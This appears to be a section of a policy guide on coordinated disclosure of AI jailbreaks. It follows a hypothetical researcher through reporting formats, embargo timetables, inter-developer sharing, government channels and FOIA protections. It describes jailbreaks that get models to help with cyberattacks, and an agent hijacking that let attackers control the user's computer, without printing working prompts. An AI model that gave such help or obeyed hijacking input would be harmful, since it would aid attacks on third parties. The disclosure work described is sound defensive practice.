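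Rowe writes in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that a company also needs to be good at ordinary security management before it starts. Otherwise it may collect dangerous prompts that nobody knows how to handle. The principles draw on the NCSC's research, AISI's evaluations of safeguards, and AISI's experience judging a public contest to attack AI agents. They would fix the worst problems with leaving reports unanswered, but they don't settle the argument over NDAs, because the two agencies leave open how public such programs should be.

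In 2026, Longpre and colleagues released FLARE-AI, a common system for reporting flaws. The existing forms they studied had between 7 and 53 fields and often left out details developers need, such as the model's version and whether the tester used an app or the programming interface. FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the reporter answers yes to the last question, the system stops the normal process and directs them to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending such material can be a crime.

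Otherwise the reporter fills in at least six required fields and as many as 30 in total. FLARE-AI then produces a machine-readable report and suggests recipients. The reporter can download the report and send it herself, or pick developers, coordinators and databases from a list and send it to all of them at once. FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default.

The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It also asked security researchers to use early prototypes to report real flaws they had already found. The researchers found some terms ambiguous and wanted an "unknown" option for questions they couldn't answer, so the team changed the form. This is decent evidence that people can fill in the form, but the team has not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. FLARE-AI can send the same report to A, B and C, but B could ignore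 it as easily as an email.

If a reporting list includes public incident databases, it is a convenient way to send a description of the flaw, but the researcher should not use it to send the working prompt.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to take over more of the work. It would check who submitters are, accept their jailbreaks all year round, and grade them by one published standard, with outside specialists verifying dangerous answers. It would then notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. After that, the finder could publish with credit and receive a bounty funded by the developers. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took.

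The clearinghouse would solve several of the researcher's problems. She could submit one report, someone with no safeguard to defend would assess it, and no single company could silence her. But the clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for every major model, which would make it an attractive target for thieves. Longpre and colleagues raise the same worry about any central store of unfixed flaws. The clearinghouse would also depend on money from the companies whose failures it publicised, and they could decline to join. CERT/CC has shown for decades that a coordinator can work with competing vendors without belonging to any of them, though vendors can patch most of the flaws it handles.

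Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to do four things until a clearinghouse exists: narrow their NDAs, run programs year-round, adopt a public grading standard with an independent appeal, and share more with each other. Narrower NDAs would probably help soonest, since a company can change its own contract without waiting for anyone else.

### The report to developer A

Suppose developer A runs an open program for cyber jailbreaks on a bounty platform. Developer B excludes jailbreaks from its program and offers a safety inbox. Developer C has no program, only a public page where users post problems with the model.

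She can send A a full report. She first sends B a short message without the prompt, asking for a named contact, a way to encrypt files and a promise to honour her TLP label. If nobody replies, she can try to reach B's safeguards staff directly, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave have often had to do, and then contact CERT/CC. She uses C's public page only to ask for a private security contact.

Her report to A consists of a main report for whoever sorts incoming submissions and an encrypted annex for the engineers who have to reproduce the flaw.

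| Item | Main report | Encrypted annex |
|---|---|---|
| System | Model and version, app or programming interface, country, dates of testing | Her account name and the time of each attempt |
| Flaw | "One prompt gets the model to help with several unrelated kinds of cyberattack request." | The exact prompt |
| Results | 40 successes in 50 attempts, how she counted a success, and how many answers contained code that ran | The 50 requests, and a few answers if A needs them |
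| Severity | Her score on each axis, the tools she compared the model with, and a second score that assumes the prompt is public | The comparison tests behind the scores |
| Possible fix | "Rewording the requests made little difference. I can explain what did." | Which features of the prompt seem to matter |
| Other developers | "Other companies' models have this flaw. I am contacting them separately." | No names. She gives them by telephone |
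| Publication | "I have not published this and have told nobody outside the affected companies. I intend to publish an account later." | Nothing |
| What she wants | A tracking number, a named contact, permission to retest after a fix, and written confirmation of safe harbor | Nothing |

If A keeps logs, it can use the account name and times to find the conversations, so she may not have to send the dangerous answers. C has no logs of what she did on her own computer, so its annex needs to include her settings and enough of the transcripts to reproduce the result.

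She encrypts the annex with A's key, so that staff at the bounty platform can sort the report without reading the prompt. If the form has a required field for the prompt, she can write "see annex". Both parts carry her TLP:AMBER+STRICT label.

She also reads the submission terms before uploading anything. If A's terms include an NDA that covers the whole finding, she should ask for an exception before submitting, because B and C need the same prompt.

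## Setting an embargo and telling other developers

The researcher has given Developer A her full report and asked B and C for a secure contact. She has told A that she intends to publish an account later, but not when. If she had found an ordinary software bug, she could wait until users could install a patch.

Keeping a software flaw secret protects users while they can do nothing about it. Once a patch is out, secrecy mostly keeps them from learning why they should install it. A software embargo therefore has a natural end, even if the vendor and the finder disagree about the number of days. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the convention as publication after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner.

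A jailbreak may never reach such a point. In 2022, before ChatGPT, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that flaws in machine-learning systems tend to differ from software flaws in four ways: patches are harder to make, many systems stay vulnerable, a flaw may affect only one user's version of a model, and working attacks are less useful in practice than they look in the laboratory. The first two points have held up fairly well, but the other two don't apply well to chatbots.

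### Fixes are partial and have a cost

CSET warned that a patch for a machine-learning flaw often fixes only part of the problem, and may be expensive or make the system work less well. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) explain in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that software flaws usually have clear remedies, but repairing a model may involve retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. A developer can instead make the classifier in front of the model stricter, but this blocks more legitimate users. Fable 5's classifiers already block some harmless debugging.

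Later tests support the warning, but they also suggest that partial protection can help a lot. UK AISI found flaws in every system it tested, but both it and FAR.AI found some models far harder to jailbreak than others. Developer A probably can't promise that its model has no jailbreaks left, but it may be able to block this one. The embargo should last only until this jailbreak stops working, because an embargo that lasted until no jailbreaks were left would never end.

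CSET also expected responsibility for security to shift from vendors to users. That is roughly true of C's model, because a company that runs its own copy has to add its own filters. But A's customers can't retrain A's model or adjust its classifiers, so they depend on A more than most software customers depend on a vendor.

### An attack works some of the time

A bug in a web server is usually either there or not, and testing the patch gives a clear answer. Models don't have such distinct states, so Cattell and colleagues want reports of their flaws to meet a standard of statistical validity. In their example, everyone expects a spam filter to miss some emails, so reporting one missed email is of little use, but reporting an easy way to get past the filter is valuable. They accept that some outputs are unacceptable even if they occur only once.

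Suppose A changes its safeguards and the jailbreak's success rate falls from 80% to 10%. An attacker who tries seven times still has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. Even 50 failures in a row would be fairly weak evidence of a fix, because a jailbreak that works 5% of the time would fail 50 times in a row about one time in thirteen. A run of 300 failures would be much stronger evidence, because it would happen only about 5% of the time if the true rate were 1%.

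CSET thought that high failure rates made these attacks more useful as warnings than as weapons, so it recommended that researchers make a greater effort to provide working exploits. It was looking at machine learning in general, where an attack might have to work despite changes in lighting or noisy sensors. Someone using a jailbreak only has to type text, and can try again if it fails. Providing a working jailbreak is a good idea in a private report to a developer but risky in a public one.

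### Several companies need different fixes

CSET's point about flaws that affect only one user's model also fits hosted chatbots poorly, since many customers use the same model. The more common problem is that a flaw is widespread. Longpre and colleagues call some flaws universal because they can affect many general-purpose systems at once.

Software flaws can also affect several vendors, but when the flaw is in a component they share, its maintainer can often write one patch for all of them. A, B and C trained their models separately, so they may need three different fixes, which will be ready at different times. If A publishes as soon as its own fix is ready, attackers may learn how to exploit B's model, but if A waits for B, more people have to keep the secret for longer.

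### Nobody can recall a downloaded model

CSET compared vulnerable models to old Windows XP computers that no longer get security updates. The comparison doesn't fit someone who uses C's model to plan an attack. The owner of an old computer is a potential victim and has a reason to upgrade, but the attacker wants the flaw and will keep the old copy of the model.

An embargo may also protect very little if attackers can get the same help from a model with no effective safeguards. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told a House subcommittee that when a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs and releases it openly, the new model can pick up the stronger one's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, and several of its members have complained about rivals copying their models this way, so they have a commercial interest in the argument.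 But if such a model is as capable as C's, hiding a jailbreak of C's model won't slow an attacker much.

### It is unclear what counts as a flaw

The program that assigns CVE identifiers defines a vulnerability as a weakness that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component. The researcher's jailbreak gets A's model to help with an attack on somebody else, but it arguably harms none of these properties in the model itself.

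Carnegie Mellon University's *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021) examined what would happen if machine-learning flaws received CVE identifiers. In 2024, Cattell and colleagues counted two flaws that had received them. CERT/CC published a note about a flaw in Cylance's malware detector, but that flaw did not receive a CVE identifier.

Coordinated Flaw Disclosure is a proposed separate process that defines a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design. The developer would state the intent and scope in an extended model card, the document that describes a model to its users. The jailbreak would count as a flaw if A's card said the model should refuse such requests. Under this rule alone, A could avoid most reports by writing a narrow card, so the proposal lets the scope expand to common uses that the developer didn't foresee and sends disputes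 to an independent panel.

AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, a note by one of the proposal's authors, says that the process was mostly untested and that a public red-teaming event was testing parts of it. Longpre and colleagues cite the proposal in their own definition of a flaw, so its vocabulary has had some influence. But if A and the researcher disagree about whether her jailbreak is a flaw, they still have no established panel to ask.

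CERT/CC and Carnegie Mellon's AI security response team, which works alongside it, have been more confident that existing practice is adequate. Two of the first lessons the team shared, after running for about six months, were that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities and that they occur throughout the whole system, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. This describes a bug in a chatbot's app or servers well, but it is a less good description of a prompt that gets a model to help a criminal.

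The team's director, Lauren McIlvenny, has since said that the team can issue CVE identifiers and public notes for flaws reported through FLARE-AI, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. The researcher can therefore ask the team for an identifier, though her jailbreak might not qualify for one.

An identifier would be especially useful for a hosted model because, as Cattell and colleagues point out, users usually can't see which version they are using, and nobody can reproduce the problem after a fix. Software researchers can install an old version to check a claim years later, but the researcher testing A's model can't, so she should save her records of the 50 attempts before A changes anything.

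### Some jailbreaks are quick to block

Despite these difficulties, some jailbreaks may need only a short embargo. If Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right, a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. A developer could, for instance, generate many variations of the researcher's prompt, train a classifier to recognise them, and switch it on without retraining the main model.

Disclosure policies for ordinary software often allow extra weeks after a patch comes out, because customers need time to install it. A and B don't need this extra time for their hosted models, because they can protect every user as soon as they change their own servers.

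The approach should work best when a jailbreak has a recognisable form. It will work less well if the prompt looks like an ordinary question from a security engineer, because a classifier that catches the prompt will also catch engineers' legitimate questions. An attacker who understands why the prompt worked may also be able to write another that the classifier doesn't recognise. A might therefore block the exact prompt in a few days but need several weeks to block the technique. The researcher should wait until the technique is blocked, although she can reasonably expect that sooner than a repair that depends on customers.

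### How long software researchers wait

CERT/CC has long used a default disclosure deadline of 45 days from the first report. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made 90 days the best-known deadline. Under the policy Willis (2025) described, a vendor that fixed a bug within 90 days got another 30 days before disclosure so that users could install the patch. Project Zero has now dropped this extra period and plans to shorten the 90-day deadline, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

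On 16 November 2026, Anthropic announced its own shorter deadlines for flaws that its models find in other people's software. The details are in its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

| Who set the period | What it covers | How long the finding stays private |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Flaws that people report to it | 45 days |
| Project Zero | Flaws that the team finds in other companies' products | 90 days. This falls to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 |
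| Anthropic | Flaws that Claude finds in other people's software | 90 days. From January 2027, 30 for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, or until a patch comes out if that is sooner |
| Anthropic | Flaws that outsiders report in its own products | Until Anthropic confirms in writing that they may disclose |
| Frontier Model Forum | Sensitive details from biology evaluations | Until a fix or a preset time, such as 12 months |

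The fourth row comes from a version of Anthropic's bounty terms on HackerOne. The terms support researchers' right to publish, but the company decides when to give the confirmation. Anthropic therefore gives volunteer maintainers of free software 30 days to fix a serious bug but sets itself no similar limit in these terms. The difficulty of fixing a model may justify a longer period, but it doesn't justify having no deadline. A company could promise 90 or even 180 days for jailbreaks and ask for more time when it needs it.

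Both teams shortened their deadlines because they think vulnerabilities no longer stay secret for as long. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports a security researcher's argument that the old 90-day model assumed the finder was probably the only person who had spotted the bug. Anthropic says that if one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes Project Zero making much the same point, and adds that attackers can now work backwards from a patch to the flaw.

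The argument only partly applies to jailbreaks. It is strongest for a model with many reliable jailbreaks, but an extra month of silence could be worthwhile for one that has resisted systematic attacks. Attackers also can't download A's new classifier and reverse-engineer it, though they can send it prompts and see what it blocks.

Infosecurity Magazine notes that the two teams disagree about severity. Anthropic sets a shorter deadline for more serious flaws, while Project Zero argues that severity has no effect on how likely attackers are to find a flaw. Project Zero is right about that, but a serious flaw does more harm if somebody finds it, which is a good reason to fix it first. The researcher should therefore use her severity scores to ask A for a quick fix, and her judgement of how easy the flaw is to find to estimate how long it is likely to stay undiscovered.

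### A timetable for A, B and C

For her jailbreak, 45 days is a reasonable default. A and B don't have to wait for customers to install anything, so 90 days seems too long. But they may need several attempts at a fix, so 30 could be too few. The period starts with her first message to each company. If it started with the company's reply, B could postpone it indefinitely by not answering.

| Day | What happens |
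|---|---|
| 0 | She sends A the full report and asks B and C for secure contacts |
| 7 | If B or C hasn't answered, she writes to its safeguards staff directly |
| 15 | If she still has no reply, she asks CERT/CC to contact the company |
| 30 | A and B send her the results of their first retests |
| 45 | The embargo on A and B ends, unless both have already met the end condition. Either can ask for 14 more days if its retests show progress |
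| 59 | The latest end for A and B, with or without a fix |

She borrowed the 15-day step and the 14-day extension from Anthropic's rules for flaws in other people's software. Those rules also set a seven-day target for flaws that attackers are already using. Seven days would be a sensible limit here too, although a developer might manage only a crude block in that time.

She also needs an end condition that she and the developers can measure. "A has fixed the jailbreak" is too vague, because A might mean only that it has blocked the exact wording. She could propose two tests, with the same definition of success as in her original report:

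- The original prompt fails in 300 attempts out of 300.
- Twenty rewordings, by someone who didn't work on the fix, each fail 15 times out of 15.

The second test is less precise, but 15 attempts would very probably expose a rewording that worked one time in five. A could pass both tests by refusing every question about computer security, so it should also check how many ordinary requests the new safeguard blocks. Otherwise customers may complain, A may quietly loosen the safeguard, and the jailbreak may start working again. She should ask to repeat the first test when A releases its next model.

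If A passes on day 20 and B doesn't, A shouldn't announce anything that would identify the technique until B passes or the embargo ends. A can still turn on its own protection immediately.

The hardest case is a company that has fixed nothing by day 59. Software researchers publish at the deadline partly because it lets users defend themselves, for example by switching off the vulnerable feature. But most of the people the jailbreak endangers don't use B's model, and seeing the prompt would do little to help them protect themselves. When the embargo ends, she can say that B has an unfixed flaw without releasing the working details. B knows she will probably withhold the prompt, so her deadline puts less pressure on it. Public embarrassment may make B act, but less reliably than the fear that attackers are about to get a working attack.

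C needs a separate decision because a fix can't end its exposure. C can correct its next release, and her label for C allows it to warn the companies that host its current model. Thirty days after that warning, the hosts will have had time to add filters, and more silence will do little to protect their users. She can then say publicly that the downloadable model has this weakness.

She can't release the prompt at that point, even if she thinks it does little harm on C's weaker model, because the same wording may still work on A's or B's. After both have passed their tests, she can set a date to reconsider releasing the prompt for C, perhaps 12 months later. If by then newer downloadable models offer the same help to anyone who asks, keeping the prompt secret serves no purpose.

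### Warnings between developers

The researcher tested three companies' models, and other companies' models may have the same flaw. She could test them all herself, but she may not have the time, money or permission.

The largest American developers can warn each other directly under the Frontier Model Forum's voluntary agreement of March 2025. The Forum had already helped with some informal warnings, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. For example, it notified researchers at other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks.

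The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws** include jailbreaks and poisoned training data. The researcher's finding belongs here.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them. A warning might describe a criminal group or the technical traces that it leaves.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

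The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the participating firms. They may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, testing models or preparing for incidents. A firm that learned of a rival's broken safeguard could use the information to check its own model, but not to win over the rival's customers.

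*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026) reports that Frontier Model Forum members have shared vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on prompts that have both legitimate and dangerous uses in biology and cybersecurity. In May it reported "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" from the first year.

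These claims are plausible, and a shared collection of jailbreaks would be useful to any safeguards team. But the Forum gives no numbers to support the claims. Outsiders can't tell how many jailbreaks the firms exchanged, how quickly a warning reached the others, whether some firms contributed much less than they received, or which safeguards changed as a result. The Forum has good reasons to keep the jailbreaks private, but an attacker would gain almost nothing from an annual count of jailbreaks exchanged or the median delay in warning other firms.

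Members also have reasons to hold back. The Frontier Model Forum says that sharing quickly loses value if companies fear penalties from regulators, legal liability or damage to their competitive position. Competition law also restricts what rival companies can agree on in private. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what firms may share under antitrust and export-control law. Such guidance would probably reassure lawyers, but it wouldn't make a company want to tell its competitors how to break its newest model.

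Suppose A and B belong to the Forum and C does not. A could pass the jailbreak to B and the other members, but her TLP:AMBER+STRICT label requires A to ask her first. She should probably agree if A names the recipients and they accept her end date. Otherwise the prompt could reach five more companies before any of them has made a commitment to her. Either way, C would not learn about the jailbreak, because the agreement covers only member firms. The Forum said in February that it planned to try sharing with other leading AI companies, and in May that it was still working on this.

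CERT/CC is therefore the better route to developers outside the Forum. FLARE-AI can send her report to CERT/CC's coordination platform, where specialists review it and, if they think it is warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. McIlvenny told Carnegie Mellon University that people who report a flaw often don't check whether other vendors have the same weakness. A coordinator can check this more easily than one researcher can. The choice of channel also affects which other organisations are warned. Longpre and colleagues found that eight of the 12 reporting systems they compared did some coordination with other organisations.

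### Software flaws that AI models find

Embargoes face a different problem when an AI model finds flaws in ordinary software. Most of these flaws can be patched in the normal way, which gives the embargo a natural end, but models now find them faster than people can check and fix them.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to its strongest cyber models so that they can secure important software. The partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, according to a survey of a limited number of them reported in CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic also scans open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, and publishes more detail about that work.

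Six outside security firms reproduce many of the flaws, judge how serious they are and write reports for the maintainers. Some maintainers ask to see unchecked findings directly. Anthropic (2026) gives the totals on its disclosure dashboard, and Coopersmith (2026) recorded earlier totals on a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
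|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one roughly tripled. The true backlog may be smaller, since maintainers sometimes fix a bug without announcing it. The firms also did not check 3,225 of the November reports before they went to maintainers, so those may include false alarms. But the backlog could also be much larger, because by November the firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws the models had produced, and had confirmed 94% of those they reviewed.

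Maintainers had already told Anthropic in May that they were short of time, and some asked it to slow down. Anthropic's policy is to agree on a pace before sending a project many reports, and to suggest patches where it can. Shorter deadlines put more pressure on maintainers. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told ITPro that they would eventually "burn out and give up". According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic has given maintainers 30 more days for serious bugs that had passed the current 90-day deadline. The extension was probably better for users than publishing unpatched flaws, but it also suggests that the new 30-day deadline will be hard to keep.

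Outsiders have had trouble checking the program's results. Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. VulnCheck, a security company, found that the dashboard showed only 27 fixed flaws nearly three weeks after its launch, although Anthropic had claimed 88 advisories. By November the dashboard linked dozens of public CVE records to named projects, which answers part of the criticism, but Anthropic is still the only source for the number of possible flaws.

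Anthropic also publishes a ledger of findings that it can't yet describe. Each entry is a hash, a string of characters calculated from the full details of a flaw. Nobody can practically work out the details from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches. The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November.

The researcher can do the same with her jailbreak. On the day she writes to A, she can add a long random string to her report, calculate a hash of the whole file and post only the hash. If A later claims to have found the flaw first, or B disputes when she reported it, she can show the file to a trusted third party to prove that she had it by that date.

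## Passing findings to governments

The researcher's timetable so far involves only the developers and, if they don't answer, CERT/CC. Some laws require large developers to report serious incidents, but an outside tester has no general duty to tell a government what she finds. Governments can't repair a company's model, but officials can test the jailbreak themselves, find out which agencies use the three models, and warn likely targets such as hospitals and power companies.

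A researcher who passes her findings to a government loses some control over what happens to them. An agency may pass her report to other agencies, release it under a public-records law, or use it as grounds for action against the developer. In June 2026, a report about one jailbreak led the US government to restrict two of Anthropic's models within about a day.

### CISA's playbook

The *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, explains how to report AI security problems to the agency. It is mainly for members of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which CISA works with companies and other governments, but others can also send information. All reporting is voluntary.

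The playbook's checklist has nine headings. Many of the questions suit a break-in better than a jailbreak, since they ask about stolen data, network addresses and the attacker's identity. The researcher could answer these parts:

| What CISA asks | Her answer |
|---|---|
| Is this an incident or a vulnerability, and did you learn of it directly? | A vulnerability, which she found herself |
| Which model, version and developer does it affect? | Three models, with the version of each |
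| What access does an attacker need? | An ordinary account for A and B, and a download for C |
| Has anyone exploited it? | Not as far as she knows |
| What is the state of the fix? | Whatever A, B and C have told her |
| What prompt did you use, and which response shows that it worked? | The prompt and one answer, through a secure channel |

The checklist has no question about success rates, so she would have to add that the jailbreak worked in 40 of 50 attempts on A's model. CISA takes the checklist by email but wants proofs of concept that aren't public to come through the encrypted vulnerability form on its website. A working jailbreak is a proof of concept, so she should send the prompt through the form.

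CISA staff then assess how urgent the report is, check its claims, remove identifying details and add what they know from other sources. They may ask the sender for more information or discuss the problem with partners. Depending on what they find, they can notify victims, share ways to detect the attack, coordinate a response or publish a warning.

CISA may share information with industry, other federal agencies, state and local governments and foreign partners, but only as far as the report's TLP label allows. If the researcher uses TLP:AMBER+STRICT, CISA would have to ask her before showing the report to CAISI, which belongs to a different department. She can save time by adding a caveat that lets CISA share the report with CAISI.

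It is less clear whether CISA wants her finding. The playbook excludes AI safety topics, which it describes as risks to human life, health, property or the environment. A bug in a chatbot's servers is therefore in scope, but a biology jailbreak apparently isn't. Her jailbreak is a cybersecurity problem, but it is also a risk to life and health because the model could help someone attack a hospital. The request for adversarial prompts suggests that CISA will accept at least some such attacks. For excluded topics, the playbook tells people to follow their own organisation's procedures, which doesn't help an independent researcher.

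### CAISI and the AI Security Institute

CAISI and UK AISI are technically better suited to handle a jailbreak finding because both test safeguards. But most of the findings they handle come from their own testing. Developers voluntarily give them access, and their staff look for weaknesses and report the results to the developer. According to the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute access to non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

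OpenAI described how this worked for ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a web browser and other software for its user. In 2025, CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in the product. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent could control the computer it was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report, and the public learned about them later.

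One day is very fast, but these flaws were partly ordinary software bugs on OpenAI's own servers. The researcher's jailbreak is more like the weaknesses AISI found in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. AISI reported those weaknesses to OpenAI, which used the reports to change its products, adjust how it enforced its policies and train its classifiers. OpenAI again published a general account afterwards, without the working attacks.

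These exchanges follow the usual order for coordinated disclosure. They probably went smoothly because the testers already had agreements with the company and knew which engineers to contact. The public accounts came mostly from the developers, who have little reason to publicize a flaw they couldn't fix, so the accounts don't show how often the process fails.

An outside researcher has no such agreement, so she should leave the prompt out of her first message to CAISI or AISI, as she did with B. Either body could help her mainly by repeating her tests. If it already has deeper access to A's or B's model, it could also compare the jailbroken model with a version that has no safeguards, which she can't do.

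### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The White House order of 2 June 2026, Executive Order 14409, created another possible destination. Section 2(d) told the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse has three jobs:

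- It coordinates scanning for software vulnerabilities, so that several organisations don't waste effort on the same code.
- It discovers vulnerabilities and checks that they are real.
- It decides which repairs are most urgent and helps to distribute the patches.

The order doesn't mention jailbreaks, and the more natural reading of section 2(d) is that it doesn't cover a jailbreak alone. Scanning, validating and patching describe work on ordinary code, and the "AI" in the name seems to refer mainly to the tools that find the flaws. Someone could still argue that a way past a language model's safeguards is a software vulnerability, since the model is software. The government could also choose to accept a jailbreak that falls outside the section.

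Anthropic's promises to the government are consistent with this reading. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company will notify "appropriate government counterparts" of significant jailbreaks, and separately that it will take part in the clearinghouse. Anthropic would probably not have made two separate promises if it thought the clearinghouse was the place to send jailbreaks.

If the researcher's jailbroken model finds an unknown flaw in a hospital's software, that flaw clearly belongs in the clearinghouse. The National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* points out that section 3 of the order, which deals with government testing of the most capable models, is a separate process. Information about a jailbreak could be useful in that process, but section 3 is for developers and gives outsiders no way to report anything.

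The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle on 14 July and announced that it had begun to take in and prioritise vulnerabilities. On a press call that day, officials said Gold Eagle was receiving and checking reports but was still building a way to distribute them without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC, helped build the part that receives reports.

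When Gold Eagle launched, the government had not specified which agency would run its daily operations, how sensitive data would be protected, or how the initiative would fit with CISA's existing programs, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

CISA answered the last question in August. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, Gold Eagle screens reports and removes duplicates, then opens a case for each suitable report in VINCE, the platform CISA already uses for coordinated disclosure. FLARE-AI can also send reports to VINCE, which Carnegie Mellon runs, so the researcher gains little by using both Gold Eagle and FLARE-AI.

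Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that outside experts called the government's promises for Gold Eagle overblown but thought it could help organisations decide what to patch first. That expectation seems fair, because Anthropic alone has sent maintainers thousands of reports that still have no known patch. A service that removes duplicates and ranks the rest would be useful even if it fixed nothing itself.

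The order gives people who submit reports very little protection. Section 3 requires confidentiality and nondisclosure rules for models that developers lend to the government, but section 2(d) has no similar wording for vulnerability reports. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so any firm protection has to come from other laws. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises companies to consider liability and confidentiality before they take part.

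### Why a CUI mark does not keep a report private

Once a US agency has a report, anyone can ask for it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The agency must release it unless one of nine exemptions applies, and if only part of the report is exempt, it must normally release the rest. Four exemptions could matter for an AI finding:

| Exemption | What it covers | Would it cover the researcher's prompt? |
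|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified information | No, because nobody has classified it |
| 3 | Information that another statute protects from release | Perhaps, under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act |
| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information | Doubtful for her, but a developer's own report would have a better chance |
| 7 | Some law-enforcement records, for instance if release could endanger someone's life | Only if the agency holds it for law enforcement |

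CUI is not on the list, and the 2010 order that created it says that the designation doesn't affect whether a law requires disclosure. If someone requests every report on jailbreaks of A's model, the agency can withhold the reports only if an exemption applies, even if they are marked "CUI//ISVI".

The laws behind ISVI, the CUI category for vulnerabilities, may not provide grounds for withholding a finding under FOIA exemption 3. Statutes enacted since late 2009 must explicitly cite that exemption to qualify, and the relevant sections, which date from 2014, don't appear to do so. An agency may still have another reason to withhold a working jailbreak, but the researcher shouldn't assume that the CUI banner is enough to prevent its release.

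If she keeps the prompt in a separate annex, as she did for developer A, the agency can release her research question and counting method without editing the prompt out of every page.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

The strongest protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, often called "CISA 2015" but distinct from the agency CISA. The Act exempts qualifying submissions from FOIA and from state and local public-records laws. According to the agency, it also bars the use of those submissions for regulatory enforcement, protects proprietary information, and shields people from liability when they share through the Department of Homeland Security's process. Mayer Brown (2025) also lists protection under antitrust law, which matters when competing developers warn each other.

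But the Act covers only "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". An indicator can be a method of defeating a security control, which the Act defines as something that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system. A prompt that hijacks an AI agent and steals its user's files fits this well. The researcher's jailbreak fits less well, for the same reason it might not qualify for a CVE identifier, so a lawyer could argue either way. CISA says only that the Act covers AI-related information "to the extent" that it qualifies.

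She should therefore write in her submission that she is sharing a cyber threat indicator for a cybersecurity purpose, and explain in a sentence why she thinks the finding is such an indicator. That may help if someone later requests the report, but it isn't guaranteed to, so she should send only the dangerous detail the agency needs.

The Act is also temporary. Congress first let it expire on 30 September 2025. Congress then revived it, let it lapse again in early 2026, and extended it to 30 September 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). A stopgap funding law has since extended it to 11 December 2026.

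A longer extension was uncertain as of early November. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* describes a provision in the House's annual defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035. The Senate had not begun debating its own version, after a vote to start failed in July. Senator Rand Paul, chair of the responsible committee, has also blocked earlier efforts to extend the Act because he wants it to address free speech.

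The date matters for anyone submitting a finding near the deadline, because the Act's protections continue for information shared under it while it was in force. If Congress does not renew the Act, a report sent on 10 December should be safer than one sent on 12 December. Gold Eagle also depends on the Act, and a senior official told The Record that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal.

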